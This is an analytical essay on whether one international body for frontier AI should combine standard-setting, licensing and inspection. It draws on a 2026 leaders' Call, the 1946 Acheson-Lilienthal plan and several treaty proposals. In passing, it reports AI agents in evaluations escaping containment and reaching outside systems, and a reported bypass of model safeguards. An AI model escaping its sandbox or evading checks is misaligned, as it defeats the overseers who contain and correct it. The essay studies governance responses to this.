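# Inspection, Licensing and Standard-Setting in One International AI Body: The Arguments and the Record of Comparable Institutions

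## The three functions and the AI institution now proposed

Governments control dangerous technologies mostly by setting standards, requiring licences and carrying out inspections. In nuclear energy, aviation and shipping, states have handed part of this work to international organisations. The idea of doing the same for artificial intelligence (AI) is several years old. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covered forty-nine proposals for new bodies. The current debate is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

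In September 2026, the leaders of twenty countries and the President of the European Commission asked the member states of the United Nations (UN) to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI. They did not settle whether one body should write the rules, grant permits and carry out inspections, or do only some of these.

### Standard-setting, licensing and inspection

Standard-setting means writing the technical or procedural rules that developers or states should follow. Licensing means granting, refusing or withdrawing permission for an activity that the law forbids without it. Inspection means having people independent of a party directly examine its sites, records, equipment or systems.

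| Function | What goes in | What comes out | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting | Research, incident reports, industry practice, bargaining between states | A general text for all cases of a kind | Nobody if the text is advisory; every developer or state in its scope if it is binding |
| Licensing | One developer's application and the evidence about it | A decision on that case: yes, no, or yes with conditions | The applicant, who may not go ahead without a yes |
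| Inspection | Access to buildings, logs, staff and the model itself | A finding of fact | The inspected party, but only to give access; the finding alone orders nothing |

An advisory standard, however detailed, binds nobody until an authority adopts it, as when a parliament copies it into law or a regulator makes it a condition of a permit. *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, an overview in Biometric Update, makes this point about AI agents, systems that act on their own through software tools. Engineers can specify how an agent proves its identity and what records it must leave, but governments still have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what penalty follows. Advisory and binding AI rules already exist at national and regional level. The overview contrasts a voluntary federal process in the United States with binding duties under Californian law and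 the European Union's AI Act.

Inspection is only one part of verification, which is the whole process of establishing whether somebody keeps a commitment. Analysts can verify a good deal from satellite images, sales records for computer chips or a company's own reports without visiting a site, so an institution with a verification task may employ no inspectors.

Inspectors of a firm visit its data centre to check whether a particular model passed a test, while auditors of a state visit the ministry to check whether the law requires such tests, whether the regulator has enough competent staff, and whether the regulator has ever penalised anyone. Audits intrude less on companies and leave each state in charge of its own industry. But a state with a good law and an active regulator can pass its audit while one of its companies conceals a dangerous model, and a careful company can operate in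 a state that would fail.

### Whether it must exist, be international, or share a body

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. People who argue for or against an "IAEA for AI" often conflate three questions about each function: whether it must exist at all, whether it must be international, and whether one body must perform it along with the others.

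Licensing is the function whose existence is most in doubt. In a November 2026 paper described by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University rejects a licensing regime, although he accepts that a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone commits an offence with it. He would instead have developers notify a regulator in confidence, assess and reduce the risk, and give different users different levels of access. These duties would apply only where there is both serious cyber capability and foreseeable exposure, and developers would not have to wait for the regulator's approval.

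Someone can also consider a function essential but see no need for it to be international. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the US government could act against the leading developers now under existing European law and the laws against computer attacks. The review of AI institutions lists other alternatives to a new body. A large jurisdiction can regulate alone and rely on its law's effects abroad, as in the familiar "Brussels Effect", or states can use or adapt existing international institutions.

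That review left open whether AI might need "hybrid" institutions that combine functions under a dual mandate like the IAEA's. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Wyckoff (2025) prefers to extend the existing spread of organisations rather than consolidate them. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, wants both international standards and international verification, but from separate bodies. According to Biometric Update, he pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, for standards and to the IAEA for verification. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Finland's President Alexander Stubb personally prefers a new institution within the UN modelled on the IAEA, though he has deliberately left the form open.

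A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. One can consistently hold that nobody should train the largest models without a licence and that only national governments should issue one. Likewise, a serious accident in a company's tests is a good reason to let outsiders see the tests, but it is not by itself a reason for those outsiders to be international officials, and still less for the same officials to write the standards.

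### One training run under all three functions

Halden, an imaginary company, plans to train a model larger than any before it. Training is a long computation that uses very large amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Halden's training run will occupy two data centres for four months.

Before the run starts, Halden reads the standards to learn which dangerous abilities to test for and at which points in the run, how to protect the weights from theft, how to seal the test environment off from the internet, and which accidents to report and how fast. Some of these rules define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger a duty or a decision. Governments have already named one candidate in general terms. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that ministers from twenty-seven countries and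 the EU agreed in Seoul in 2024 that severe risks could arise if a frontier model could meaningfully assist non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The standard-setters have to turn that statement into a test with a pass mark. They must choose the tasks, decide how much help counts as "meaningful", and choose a baseline for comparison, such as a person with only a search engine.

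Halden then applies for a licence. The licensing body lets the training run begin on condition that Halden halts and reports if an interim version reaches a threshold, and it requires a second application before release. It matters a great deal when Halden needs permission. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic separately reported that systems in its evaluations had reached outside computers. Biometric Update points out that these incidents all happened in testing, before the systems reached customers, so a licence for release alone would have come too late to prevent them. A licence for training comes early enough, but the licensing body must judge the model from a forecast of its abilities because the model does not exist yet.

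Inspectors visit during the run. They compare the chip and electricity logs with the size of run that Halden declared, repeat some of the tests on a version they pick themselves, and question engineers. Later, they check that the version Halden releases is the one it tested. Halden must give them almost as much access as its own staff have, which is roughly what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed for outside evaluators.

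Without standards, the inspectors can describe what they find but cannot call it a breach, and the licensing body decides by its own criteria, so Halden cannot know in advance what it must do to get a license. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after concern about a reported bypass of their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for eighteen days. The directive was not part of a licensing regime, but in effect a government withdrew a permission, and Biometric Update notes that the case raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could review it. A published standard would at least have given a reviewer criteria for judging the decision.

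Without inspection, the licence depends on Halden's own file. Current practice is close to this. OpenAI, for example, rates its own models against "High" and "Critical" thresholds for cybersecurity. A developer's file could be wrong because of an honest mistake as well as dishonesty. Anthropic's systems got out of their test environment because a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic could have sincerely declared beforehand that the environment was sealed and still been wrong.

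Without licensing, if inspectors find in the third month that the model has passed the threshold for biological weapons, they record the finding, but Halden may continue the run until a national regulator, a court or a meeting of governments orders it to stop. Under a licence with the halt condition, Halden must wait for the authority's approval before continuing. Requiring this approval is the main thing licensing adds to good standards and honest inspection, and it is also why licensing is the most intrusive of the three functions.

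### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is short. After noting that capable systems have recently circumvented test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, the signatories make three requests:

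- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
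- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The proposal explicitly lists standard-setting. It also includes verification, but uses the verb "enable", which falls well short of a duty to inspect. An institution could enable verification by approving private evaluators, collecting their reports, or publishing test methods for national regulators to use. News reports have tended to strengthen the wording. In cash.ch's account, the institution would set "binding" standards and carry out checks itself, but neither is in the text. Stubb's own description is softer. In the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), he speaks of international bodies that can set standards, follow their verification and convene states. He uses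 the plural, so even the initiators' wording varies on whether there would be one institution or several.

The Call includes no licensing power. Its closest provision is mandatory testing, but the signatories address that request to companies and do not say who may forbid a release when a model fails. When a model crosses a threshold, the institution convenes a meeting of states, whereas a licensing regime would make a decision.

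This approach has some advantages. States need not agree beforehand on how to respond to abilities that nobody has yet seen, and no government has to give an international official a veto over its companies. But the text doesn't specify what the developer must do in the meantime, so by default Halden's run continues while ministers travel to the meeting. It also doesn't specify who would establish that a model had crossed the threshold. If the developer is the only source, the meeting depends on self-reporting, and convening works only as well as those reports are verified.

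The omission is consistent with the organisers' general approach. InfoCom reports that they chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, and licensing would give a regulator a standing power to impose either on a particular firm. The Call also has no legal force. As the Hindustan Times notes, it creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate all of this.

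Sources differ on how many countries signed. The list on the Finnish President's website has twenty-two names but covers twenty countries, because two signatories are Finnish and one represents the European Commission. Støre, Stubb and Finland's Prime Minister, Petteri Orpo, signed, as did the heads of state or government of Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, President of the Commission. InfoCom gives twenty-two countries, probably because it counted each name as a country. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives twenty-one countries plus the Commission, perhaps because it counted Finland twice. The United States and China, home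 to most frontier developers, did not sign.

The list of signatories remained open, and interest in the initiative extends beyond it. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that leaders from thirty-one countries joined an online meeting on the Call, among them the foreign minister of Romania, which was not on the original list. Attendance does not show that a country signed, and Biometric Update still gave the number of signatories as twenty-two in late November, though it may have repeated the launch figure. There is no firm evidence of later additions.

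### International AI bodies that already exist

The signatories want UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms". One such mechanism is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence. It has issued a first thematic brief, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to join its work, according to Sada El-Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Standard-setters could use the Panel's findings, but the Panel does not write standards itself and has no power to inspect or license.

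The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. All 193 member states took part in its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second will be in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Dialogue also performs none of the three functions. It convenes states, as the Call's institution would, but on scheduled dates, so if a model crossed a threshold in August 2026, the Dialogue would not meet until the following May.

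The network of AI safety institutes, which governments agreed to form at the 2024 Seoul summit, comes closest to inspection. Its members are national technical bodies, and a UK government press release describes their joint task as sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks and monitoring safety incidents. The network has no authority to demand entry to a developer's premises or access to a model, its shared methods are not binding, and it issues no licences.

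The ITU already does some standard-setting for AI. Biometric Update reports that the ITU's focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents started in July 2026 with the backing of fifty-four governments, and that the study group that writes its security standards went from eight work items on AI agents to twenty-five in a year. This work covers how to identify, monitor and suspend agents, but not what level of ability makes a model too dangerous to train or release. The standards are also advisory until governments adopt them. No international body today has the authority to inspect or license AI developers.

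## The case for one body with all three functions

Each time Halden's imaginary training run lacked one of the three functions, the other two lost much of their value. Defenders of a combined institution start from this interdependence. Licensing requires criteria and someone to check that applicants meet them. Inspectors need rules to inspect against and an authority that can act on a breach. Standards become outdated unless inspectors report what they find.

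One organisation can get what it needs from another through a treaty duty to report or a shared text, so the functions do not necessarily have to share a body. The argument for combining them is only as strong as the cases in which such an exchange would fail.

### What each function needs from the others

A licensing body can adopt criteria that another organization maintains, as long as they are precise enough to decide a case. Capability thresholds for frontier AI are not that precise yet. Until somebody defines what counts as "meaningful" help with a biological weapon, licensing officials will have to decide case by case, and after a dozen decisions they will in effect have written the standard. This is a good reason to keep licensing and standard-setting in one body while the rules are new, but it weakens as the rules become more precise.

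Evidence is harder to pass between organisations than criteria are. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that joins all three functions. They want to stop anyone building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely. Under their draft, a state must report a large training run before it starts and open the training code and data to an international technical body. The body's staff see the data under supervision, and inspectors may not take any of it out of the building. Much of what they learn therefore stays on site, and a separate licensing authority would have to decide from a summary.

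Separating the functions can also delay decisions. Suppose Halden's model passes a threshold in the third month of a four-month run. If the inspectors have to write up the finding, clear it for confidentiality and send it to another organisation, most of the remaining month may pass before anyone decides what to do. Scher and colleagues propose letting the body that monitors the run also order a pause. Separate bodies could avoid the delay by letting inspectors suspend a run until the licensing authority rules, but the inspectors would then hold part of the licensing power, so some overlap between the two functions looks hard to avoid.

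The rule an inspector needs is much easier to get from another body, since a published text works equally well whoever wrote it. The sanction can also come from elsewhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would inspect, and a separate agreement under which a country whose regulation the agency had not certified could not import the most advanced AI chips. This works only if exporting states enforce the restriction, and they might prefer to keep selling to an ally. But a combined body would have the same difficulty, because it would also lack a customs service and have to rely on states to enforce a trade penalty.

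The case for a single body is strongest for standard-setting. Scher and colleagues' draft bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that a computer performs. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, someone would have to lower the limit by a factor of 81, to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, for the ban to catch the same abilities after four years. The draft's ban on research into better training methods should slow this trend, but a single invention can reduce the operations needed by more than an average year's progress does. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold reduction on its own, equal to about two years of progress. People who read the training code are the most likely to notice such a jump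 early.

Changing one rule can also force a change in another. The draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for seeking approval, and two years to reach 10^24, the threshold for the ban. If the ban threshold dropped to 10^23, the same chips would reach it in 73 days, and the limit on unmonitored clusters would probably have to drop too. The ban is a licensing rule, while the cluster limit determines where inspectors look, and a combined body can change both on the same day. The draft lets the body's director-general make such changes immediately when delay would be dangerous, but they lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approves them.

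Separate bodies could manage much of this through joint committees, staff exchanges and a duty to report new techniques within days. Their weakness is secrecy, because a report that left out the companies' secrets would also leave out much of the detail that standard-setters need. Belfield describes how the same people could both test and set standards. If national AI safety institutes agree on the best way to run an evaluation and then apply it at home, they have made a standard. Those institutes belong to different governments, so although testing and standard-setting have to be close together, they may not need a single international organisation.

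Another argument for a single body is that it would make responsibility clear. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD official complains that many members of the UN Security Council, when they discussed AI in September 2026, insisted that the Council should not impinge on the work of other UN agencies. The official fears that "when everyone is in charge, no one is". After an accident at Halden, each of three bodies could blame the other two, which a single body could not do. This is a fair argument against vague mandates. It is weaker against three bodies with clear mandates, though somebody would still have to settle the cases that fall between them.

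### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

The argument that inspection cannot stand alone predates AI, and its classic statement concerns the atomic bomb. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

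Like most people at the time, the consultants first looked for an inspection system that would let every nation develop atomic energy while promising not to make bombs. They unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not provide security, and within a month agreed on the essentials of a different plan. The work that leads to a power plant is largely the same as the work that leads to a bomb, so an inspector in a lawful factory would have to find out what its owner intended. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check individuals as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

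The consultants also doubted that an inspection agency could hire the right people. The job would mostly be policing, auditing and looking for bad faith, which would give the inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Without first-rate staff, the agency would fall behind the technology. Inspectors can't search intelligently for a factory that runs on a principle they have never heard of, and a cheat will hide the discoveries that make cheating possible. They concluded that the agency had to be at least as inventive and well informed as anyone trying to evade it, so it had to do its own research and development. That work would also give good scientists a reason to join.

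Research would give inspectors the expertise they needed, but they would still have far too much to inspect. The proposed solution was to take the dangerous activities away from nations altogether and give them to an international Atomic Development Authority. The chapter on the Authority's functions, which Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces in part, begins with raw materials. The Authority would own the world's useful uranium and thorium, or control them through leases, and keep surveying for new deposits. This was conceivable because uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction.

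Ownership would make inspection much simpler. Where national mines are lawful, inspectors have to trace the ore and prove that some of it went to a weapon. If only the Authority may mine, any other mine is a breach, whatever its owner intends. Nations would get small amounts of fissile material from the Authority for peaceful uses. This would in effect make the Authority a licensing body, since a country without the material could not run a reactor.

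The argument about recruitment applies to AI better than the argument about ownership. An AI inspectorate would also need people who understand the newest methods, and they would probably also find pure auditing dull. But an inspectorate with a good laboratory of its own could offer them research without issuing licences or writing binding rules. The recruitment forecast was also untested in 1946, and the IAEA's later record is better evidence. Ownership is far from anything now proposed. The closest equivalent would be an international body that trained the frontier models itself, which goes well beyond the three functions and which the signatories of the September 2026 Call did not request. Belfield does want a joint project to train frontier models, but it would be a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies, separate from his inspection agency.

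### Why the plan failed

Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a version of the plan to the UN in June 1946. His version added punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first, and the two sides never agreed.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews forty-three works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Drawing on Zaidi and Dafoe, Hatz writes that support for the Baruch Plan eroded because of the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring inside the United States. She also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

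None of this shows that an authority with combined powers would have worked badly, since it never opened. The political difficulties came partly from the times and partly from the plan itself. One of the consultants' criteria was that if the system collapsed, "any nation such as the United States" should still be relatively secure compared with the others. Control would move in stages from raw materials to factories and only then to explosives, and Acheson's committee pointed out that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. From the Soviet point of view, this meant opening its mines early but not gaining equality with the United States until the final stage.

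Americans had reasons to dislike the plan too. The committee estimated that the information needed just for the negotiations might save a capable rival up to a year in a five-year weapons programme. The consultants admitted that any plan of international control would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly. They also admitted that theirs, once in full operation, would remove nearly all of the country's advantages (Atomic Archive also reproduces the passage containing both admissions).

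A body that only set standards, or only inspected, would have required much less of either side. The Baruch Plan's failure leaves the design untested in operation, but it is evidence against asking rivals to hand over every power in one agreement while one of them is ahead. Hatz reports a similar lesson from Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one nation's lead. They contrast the plan with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which became possible once the superpowers were equally vulnerable and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

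In 1946 the United States led in atomic energy and proposed international control of it. It now opposes such control of AI. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. He added that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. A combined body would need his government's consent, and so far he has offered only national oversight.

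### Recent proposals for AI

Belfield models his proposed agency on the IAEA. It would develop safety and security standards for frontier AI, monitor and inspect compliance, and promote research and the sharing of benefits. It would examine firms and data centres directly, whereas the body in an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues would certify jurisdictions. Belfield calls this difference a matter of degree. He wants the agency to grow in steps. National institutes would first evaluate new models and share their findings, and governments would turn the results into common standards. The agency would monitor compliance and try out audits of data centres only after that.

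In this scheme, national regulators would keep control over permission to train. They might in time require companies to get approval before starting a run above a threshold (Belfield mentions 10^26 FLOP), and might also decide on release. The agency would certify states, and a country that lost its certificate would lose access to chips, so the certificate would be close to a licence for countries that buy their chips abroad.

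The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give its technical body much stronger powers. The body would set the thresholds, keep a list of approved training techniques, approve every transfer of AI chips and decide which research is off limits. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present in the data centre, and either could refuse. They would check that the code used only approved techniques. This would combine inspection and licensing almost completely, since the inspectors who examine a run would also approve it.

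Halden could not get a licence under this draft. Its model is larger than any before it, and the ban begins below the size of several models that existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions above the ban's threshold for activities it considered safe, for example in medicine or self-driving cars. Otherwise, licensing applies to medium-sized runs with familiar methods, where the decision is comparatively easy. Nobody would have to make the hardest decision in frontier AI licensing, which is whether a new frontier model is safe enough.

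Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, the text of his address of 23 September 2026, calls for frontier AI to be licensed like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to convince outside experts that neither training a system nor deploying it would be dangerous. They would also have to report security incidents and carry liability insurance. Bengio wants a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them and international agreements to support all these measures, but he names no international body to license or inspect. In the industries he lists, national or regional authorities usually issue the licences. He strongly supports having the functions but says little about whether one body should perform all three.

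| Power of the international body | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting | Yes, by harmonising national rules | Yes: thresholds, approved techniques, limits on research | Common definition of incidents; no body named |
| Inspection | Yes: monitoring first, data-centre audits later | Yes, continuous and on site | Proof of safety to independent experts; no body named |
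| Licensing of developers | No; national regulators may approve training and release | Yes, for runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP; most larger runs banned | Licensing wanted; no body named |
| Control of chips | Separate agreement bars exports to countries without a certificate | Tracks production and approves transfers | None mentioned |
| Promotion of AI and sharing of benefits | Yes, as half of a dual mandate | Limited to access for permitted uses | None assigned to a body |

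Only Scher and colleagues put all three functions into one international body, and they do so to stop frontier development. Belfield combines standards with inspection because he wants development to continue safely. None of the three papers contains a worked-out design for an international body that has all three functions and regularly approves or rejects new frontier models.

### What defenders concede

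Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement could help an authoritarian government. It would concentrate AI infrastructure in a limited number of places and require monitoring of training runs and researchers, and verification could leak sensitive information. One of the verification methods they list would let the governing council switch off chips remotely if it could not confirm compliance. They argue that the alternative is worse because, if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence. They also suggest that narrow powers, shared control among several countries and transparency would limit abuse. Their comparison is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence soon, since anyone who doubts that would be weighing the new powers against a smaller danger.

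The United States and China would run the body from the start as the first members of its council, which appoints and can recall the director-general and adopts and funds the budget. Each could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting who leads in AI, and they leave room for more members. Other governments might well see it as capture written into the treaty. Baruch wanted to remove the great powers' veto over punishment and could not get Soviet agreement, while this draft seeks the two powers' consent by giving each a veto. Hatz notes a related criticism, that schemes run by a club of technologically advanced states risk dividing the world into those with access and those without, as critics say the nuclear regime did.

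Putting all three functions in one body also means that a single failure can affect the whole system. If the United States and China fell out, either could refuse approval for every monitored run, and the council could not agree to renew an emergency change in the thresholds. A mistake in the list of approved techniques would affect every site at once. Apart from the wider objection that inspectors cannot check software as they check nuclear material, a technical weakness is that Belfield, like Scher and colleagues, relies on frontier training needing large, visible concentrations of chips. Belfield accepts that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across many sites removed that need.

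Scher and colleagues partly guard against a failure of the institution they propose. The American and Chinese governments would verify compliance in parallel with the technical body and keep using their own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues also expect that several agreements would in practice cover what their draft puts in one, as happened with nuclear weapons, where separate treaties created the IAEA, banned the spread of weapons and limited the superpowers' arsenals.

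## The case for dividing the functions, or for no new body

Scher and colleagues want the most powerful central body, but even they expect several agreements to share its work. Other supporters of international control of AI would keep the powers separate from the start. Some would let national governments license developers and have an international organisation check the governments. Others expect a loose collection of specialised organisations to do better than any single one. The US government rejects a global authority altogether, and its objection matters more than most because US companies build many of the leading models.

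### Certifying states and leaving licences to them

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for keeping licences national. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions, meaning states and their regulators, instead of firms or AI projects. The idea comes from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation. The plan excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence use.

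The plan assumes the leading AI states have already begun to regulate at home. Their regulators help other countries set up similar agencies, and together they agree on minimum standards. A group of states then founds the IAIO, which works with national regulators to turn those minimums into standards for data centres, AI firms and the regulators themselves. To certify a state, the IAIO's auditors check whether its law includes the standards and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them. They would probably also check whether the system achieves defined results.

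The national regulator issues the licences. Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds that the standards could require every certified state to have:

- One covers each model trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP. The developer describes the training method, data and hardware in advance, and either the developer or a third party assesses the risks. The regulator can check that the run used the declared hardware, and it also controls access to the finished model.
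- Another covers the firm, which has to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
- Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips need one too. They may not rent computing power to unlicensed firms, and they must report customers who train frontier models.

Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training runs starting at the same threshold, 10^24 FLOP. Under this plan, a national regulator would decide whether to allow those runs.

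Halden would therefore apply at home, and no international official would need to see its code. However, a government that lacks the staff to supervise its own firms could ask the IAIO to monitor them as a service, while keeping the power to punish them. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, on why a state might want this. He compared the agency's inspections to a lift company's, and pointed out that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might be less credible than one from the company.

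Certified states would enforce certification through trade by banning imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions. If Halden's country lost its certificate, Halden could not sell its model in certified markets, and a carmaker that had used the model to design its brakes could not sell the cars there. Certified states could also stop exporting AI chips to the country. Trager and colleagues cite a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

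An optional rule would make the sanctions harder to avoid. To get or keep a certificate, a state would have to write the trade bans into its own law. Governments usually have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each hopes another will do it. Under this rule, punishment would follow by default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it.

The main advantage of a domestic regulator over an international inspectorate is secrecy. Trager and colleagues think an international body scrutinising the most advanced firms would probably spread those firms' techniques, because checking that a system is safe requires close access to how its developers built it. A domestic regulator could have this access without passing the techniques to a foreign rival. It could also act at once under its own law, whereas the IAEA refers violations to the Security Council, a process that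 Trager and colleagues call highly politicised.

Standard-setters need to know about new training methods to keep the rules up to date, and secrecy makes this difficult. This was the best argument for a single body, and Trager and colleagues partly answer it. Some tests, such as whether a model will give instructions for a terrorist attack, require little secret knowledge. For computing thresholds, regulators could estimate how efficient training has become, without learning the methods, by comparing the computation used to train a model with its benchmark scores. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining it, although other states would find this less persuasive. The benchmark comparison is useful, but only after a developer has trained a model with the new method, and someone who read the code could have warned the standard-setters earlier.

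The plan is also better at disciplining regulators than at stopping a particular run. If Halden's regulator ignores a warning in the third month, the IAIO's auditors may not discover this until long after the model is on sale. The country then loses its certificate, and its honest companies suffer along with Halden. That threat may keep regulators careful, but nobody outside the country can halt the run. Customs officers would have trouble telling which products contain uncertified AI. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export control methods would have to develop further.

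### When the leading AI state fails

All of this works best against a small or medium-sized country that needs the certified markets more than they need it. The United States is in the opposite position. It has no licensing regime for frontier models, so it would fail its first audit if the standards required one. Certified states would then have to ban goods with American AI anywhere in their supply chains, which could now include a large part of their imports and much of the software their companies use.

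An import ban would cut the certified states off from AI models, as the Anthropic shutdown of June 2026 did on a smaller scale. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) says the models became unavailable worldwide because of the government, not because of any technical or business problem. A ban would remove many more models for much longer, and the certified states would be imposing it on themselves.

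The restriction on exports would not help much either. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands are among the few countries whose controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment affect others. Japan and the Netherlands could in principle withhold equipment from American factories, but they seem very unlikely to do so to an ally over a failed audit.

Trager and colleagues foresee part of the problem. They write that if a key state left the version of the agreement with compulsory sanctions, others might follow, and the agreement could collapse or shrink to one in which each state decides for itself whether to restrict trade. The departure of a few large markets might be enough to cause this. They suggest starting with a small group of states and adding others over time, and reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear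 technology. Reserved seats might persuade the United States to join, but would also give it a vote in the organisation that decides whether the country has failed.

A group without the United States would still have some leverage, because the import rule depends on where a developer trained a model, not on who owns the developer. An American company could keep its foreign customers by training in a certified country, if its own government allowed that. The rule would give American companies a reason to want the United States certified. The strength of that reason depends on whether certified markets would close to uncertified countries, which nobody can know beforehand. If a major AI-producing country lost its certificate, or never sought one, and certified states kept buying its models, that would be strong evidence against jurisdictional certification as a substitute for international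 licences.

### Four institutions for different kinds of work

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Trager and Bengio also co-wrote, surveys possible institutions more broadly. It lists eight functions that might be needed internationally, four concerning research and access to technology and four concerning rules and enforcement. It groups these into four model institutions, each of which could be a new organisation or an adaptation of an existing one.

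| Institution | What it would do | A precedent | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on benefits and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Political pressure; little existing research to assess |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA | Rules that fall behind the technology; states that stay out |
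| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries | Spreading technology that has dangerous uses |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading safety researchers computing power and models to study | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from developers |

This division does not separate standard-setting, licensing and inspection. Ho and colleagues define monitoring compliance to include audits, evaluations and the issuing of certificates and licences, so their Governance Organization could hold all three functions if it did everything they consider possible. They are hesitant about monitoring, however. It can range from self-reporting through audits of states to inspections of large data centres, and they expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes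 more intrusive.

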